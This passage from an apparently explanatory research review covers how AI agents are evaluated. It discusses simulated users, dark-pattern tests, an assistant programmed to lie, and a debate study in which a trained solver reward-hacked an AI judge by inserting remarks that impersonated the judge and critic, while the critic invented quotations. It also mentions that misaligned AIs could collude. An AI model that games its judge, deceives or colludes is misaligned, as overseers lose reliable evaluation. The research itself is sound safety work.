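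A simulated customer's small unrealistic habit can also hide an agent's failures. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, a simulated customer who had to look up an order by clicking through the website volunteered account details that the agent hadn't asked for, and with them the agent completed the return. A second simulated customer, which could fetch the order number directly, gave only the number, and the agent wrongly concluded that the order didn't exist. Across the experiments, the second type of simulator exposed up to 42% more distinct failures than the first, as counted by an LLM.

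Neither human test measures how realistically a simulated user responds to manipulation. Annotators can judge whether a message sounds like a person, but not whether its writer would give way to flattery or regret a decision a week later. The design that makes a simulated user realistic may even make its response to manipulation less realistic. Wu and colleagues' simulator holds to the original programmer's intentions so that every agent faces the same task, whereas a manipulated person's intentions have often changed. Their simulator also works best on tasks with clear goals, and it can't interrupt the agent or edit files.

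A better test is to try the same manipulation on both and compare the results, as Guo and colleagues did with dark patterns on shopping sites. People avoided 67.5% of the planted tricks, and the five AI agents avoided between 62.4% and 68.3%. The overall difference between people and agents was not statistically significant. The similar averages hide some large differences on particular tricks:

| Trick | People avoided | Agents avoided (range) |
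|---|---|---|
| Pre-ticked options | 44% | 13–37% |
| Disguised advertisements | 60% | 45–84% |
| Pop-up advertisements | 86% | 66–100% |

With only 29 people, none of the differences between people and a particular agent on a particular trick was significant. But the agents' mistakes often had different causes from people's. Agents that could read a page's code found the nearly invisible button for closing a pop-up, while agents that saw only a screenshot often missed it. The agents that read the code did worse on disguised advertisements, because they tended to look at the button without the small "Advertisement" label above it. People said that they dismissed such things by reflex, often without reading them.

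Guo and colleagues want researchers to check agents' results against real human data. Their participants were young, well educated and used to shopping online. Earlier research has found that older and less educated people are more susceptible to dark patterns, so the agents resembled people who were probably among the hardest to trick.

*Learning to Lie* makes a similar comparison. The assistant chose its lies from the record of right and wrong answers, not from how the players divided their points, so Musaffar and colleagues could replay the same games with LLMs dividing the points. The LLMs scored about as well as the human teams, and the attacks significantly lowered every LLM's score. People and LLMs seem to share a weakness, though some of the resemblance may come from the players' own words. The LLMs had read the players' discussions, and the one LLM the researchers tested without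 those discussions did worse.

### Giving the judge a critic

Fresh judges miss exploits partly because they have little time and nobody points out the flaw. One remedy is debate, in which a second AI argues against the output before the judge decides. In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is RLHF with an AI judge in place of people.

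The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition-style maths problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acted as the judge, reading each solution and voting eight times on whether the answer was right. The reward was the share of votes in favour. In the debate version, the model in training also acted as a critic, writing a short attack on the solution for the judge to read before voting. The critic's reward was higher when fewer votes favoured the solution. Neither version used the correct answers in training, but the researchers used them afterwards to measure how well the judge did.

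Their measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepted, TN is the number of wrong answers it rejected, FP is the number of wrong answers it accepted, and FN is the number of right answers it rejected. The MCC is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Accuracy can be misleading. If 73% of the answers are right, a judge that accepts 99% of right answers and 99% of wrong ones will be correct about 73% of the time, although its MCC is 0.

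Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily during training. The solver learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge or the critic. These remarks appeared in about 90% of its solutions 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. A developer without an answer key could have noticed the inserted remarks and the shorter replies in the logs.

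With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the solver didn't develop the same tricks. The solver's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The gain from adding a critic is modest, but Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak, because a developer with no answer key can't tell when to stop training.

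In early experiments without a length limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing very long critiques, so the researchers limited them to between 50 and 150 words. They report in their summary that the critic still used capital letters and demanded that the judge find a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". When they weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, the critic often invented quotations. Letting the solver reply to the critic improved the weakened judge's verdicts.

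In another experiment, the researchers trained the critic with the correct answers, and it learned to label solutions accurately as right or wrong. But it improved slowly when it was rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. A critic may therefore find an exploit and still fail to persuade the judge that it exists.

This is evidence that a critic helps an LLM judge detect errors in maths, but the experiments involved no human judges. Kenton and colleagues describe earlier results with people as mixed. In the first experiments, people judged short debates between other people about reading passages, and the debates did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. Later work found that debate helped when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were GPT-4.

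In a fresh-judge check, even a modestly helpful critic could save a lot of money. In the earlier example, where 80% of the exploits fooled people, a critic that reduced that share to 50% would widen the gap from two points to five and cut the number of verdicts needed from about 1,860 to 316. But a critic could also lead judges to reject good work. If this happened with one in twenty of the good outputs that the human model had approved, it would add another four points to the gap, which the developer would wrongly attribute to the agent. The developer can measure this effect by including outputs already known to be good.

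The critic's honesty also matters more in such a check than in training. In their summary of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton write that they can accept a lying critic because they discard the debate afterwards and keep only the solver. A developer who uses fresh judges to measure quality relies on their verdicts, so a critic's lies would distort the result. Checking the critic's quotations automatically would remove one kind of lie.

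Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find flaws in that source unless something in the training prevents it. They expect people to design the rules of debate and audit the results instead of judging each output, since a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens. They also warn that two misaligned AIs could collude to fool the judge.

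### No direct comparison yet

A narrow search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no study that measures how well developers detect both failures in the same agent. Such a study may exist, because the search didn't cover older work or work that used different terms.

Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment is probably the closest to a direct comparison, but both of its chatbots had learned from simulated customers, so neither had learned to manipulate live judges. Williams and colleagues studied manipulation using only simulated users, and Musaffar and colleagues programmed their assistant to deceive.

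A direct comparison would train one copy of an agent on a simulated human judge's scores and another copy on ratings from consenting people. The task would need outcomes that researchers can check, such as shopping where people can return what they buy. Separate teams with equal time and money would then look for problems in the agents without knowing whether there were any. Some agents would have to have no problems so that the study could measure false alarms.

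The study would also need many agents, because even thousands of outputs from one agent would reveal little about other agents. If investigators found 80% of the exploits and 60% of the manipulation, the study would need about 82 agents that exploit the simulated judge and 82 that manipulate people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In Su's experiments, one run in 16 produced an exploit. At that rate, getting 82 exploiting agents would take about 1,300 training runs.

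Researchers can avoid most of those runs by planting exploits, as Wang, Hao and colleagues did with their biased judges. Planting manipulation would mean training an agent to mislead volunteers, and an ethics committee would probably allow only mild forms. These may not leave the same traces as the serious manipulation that developers most need to find.
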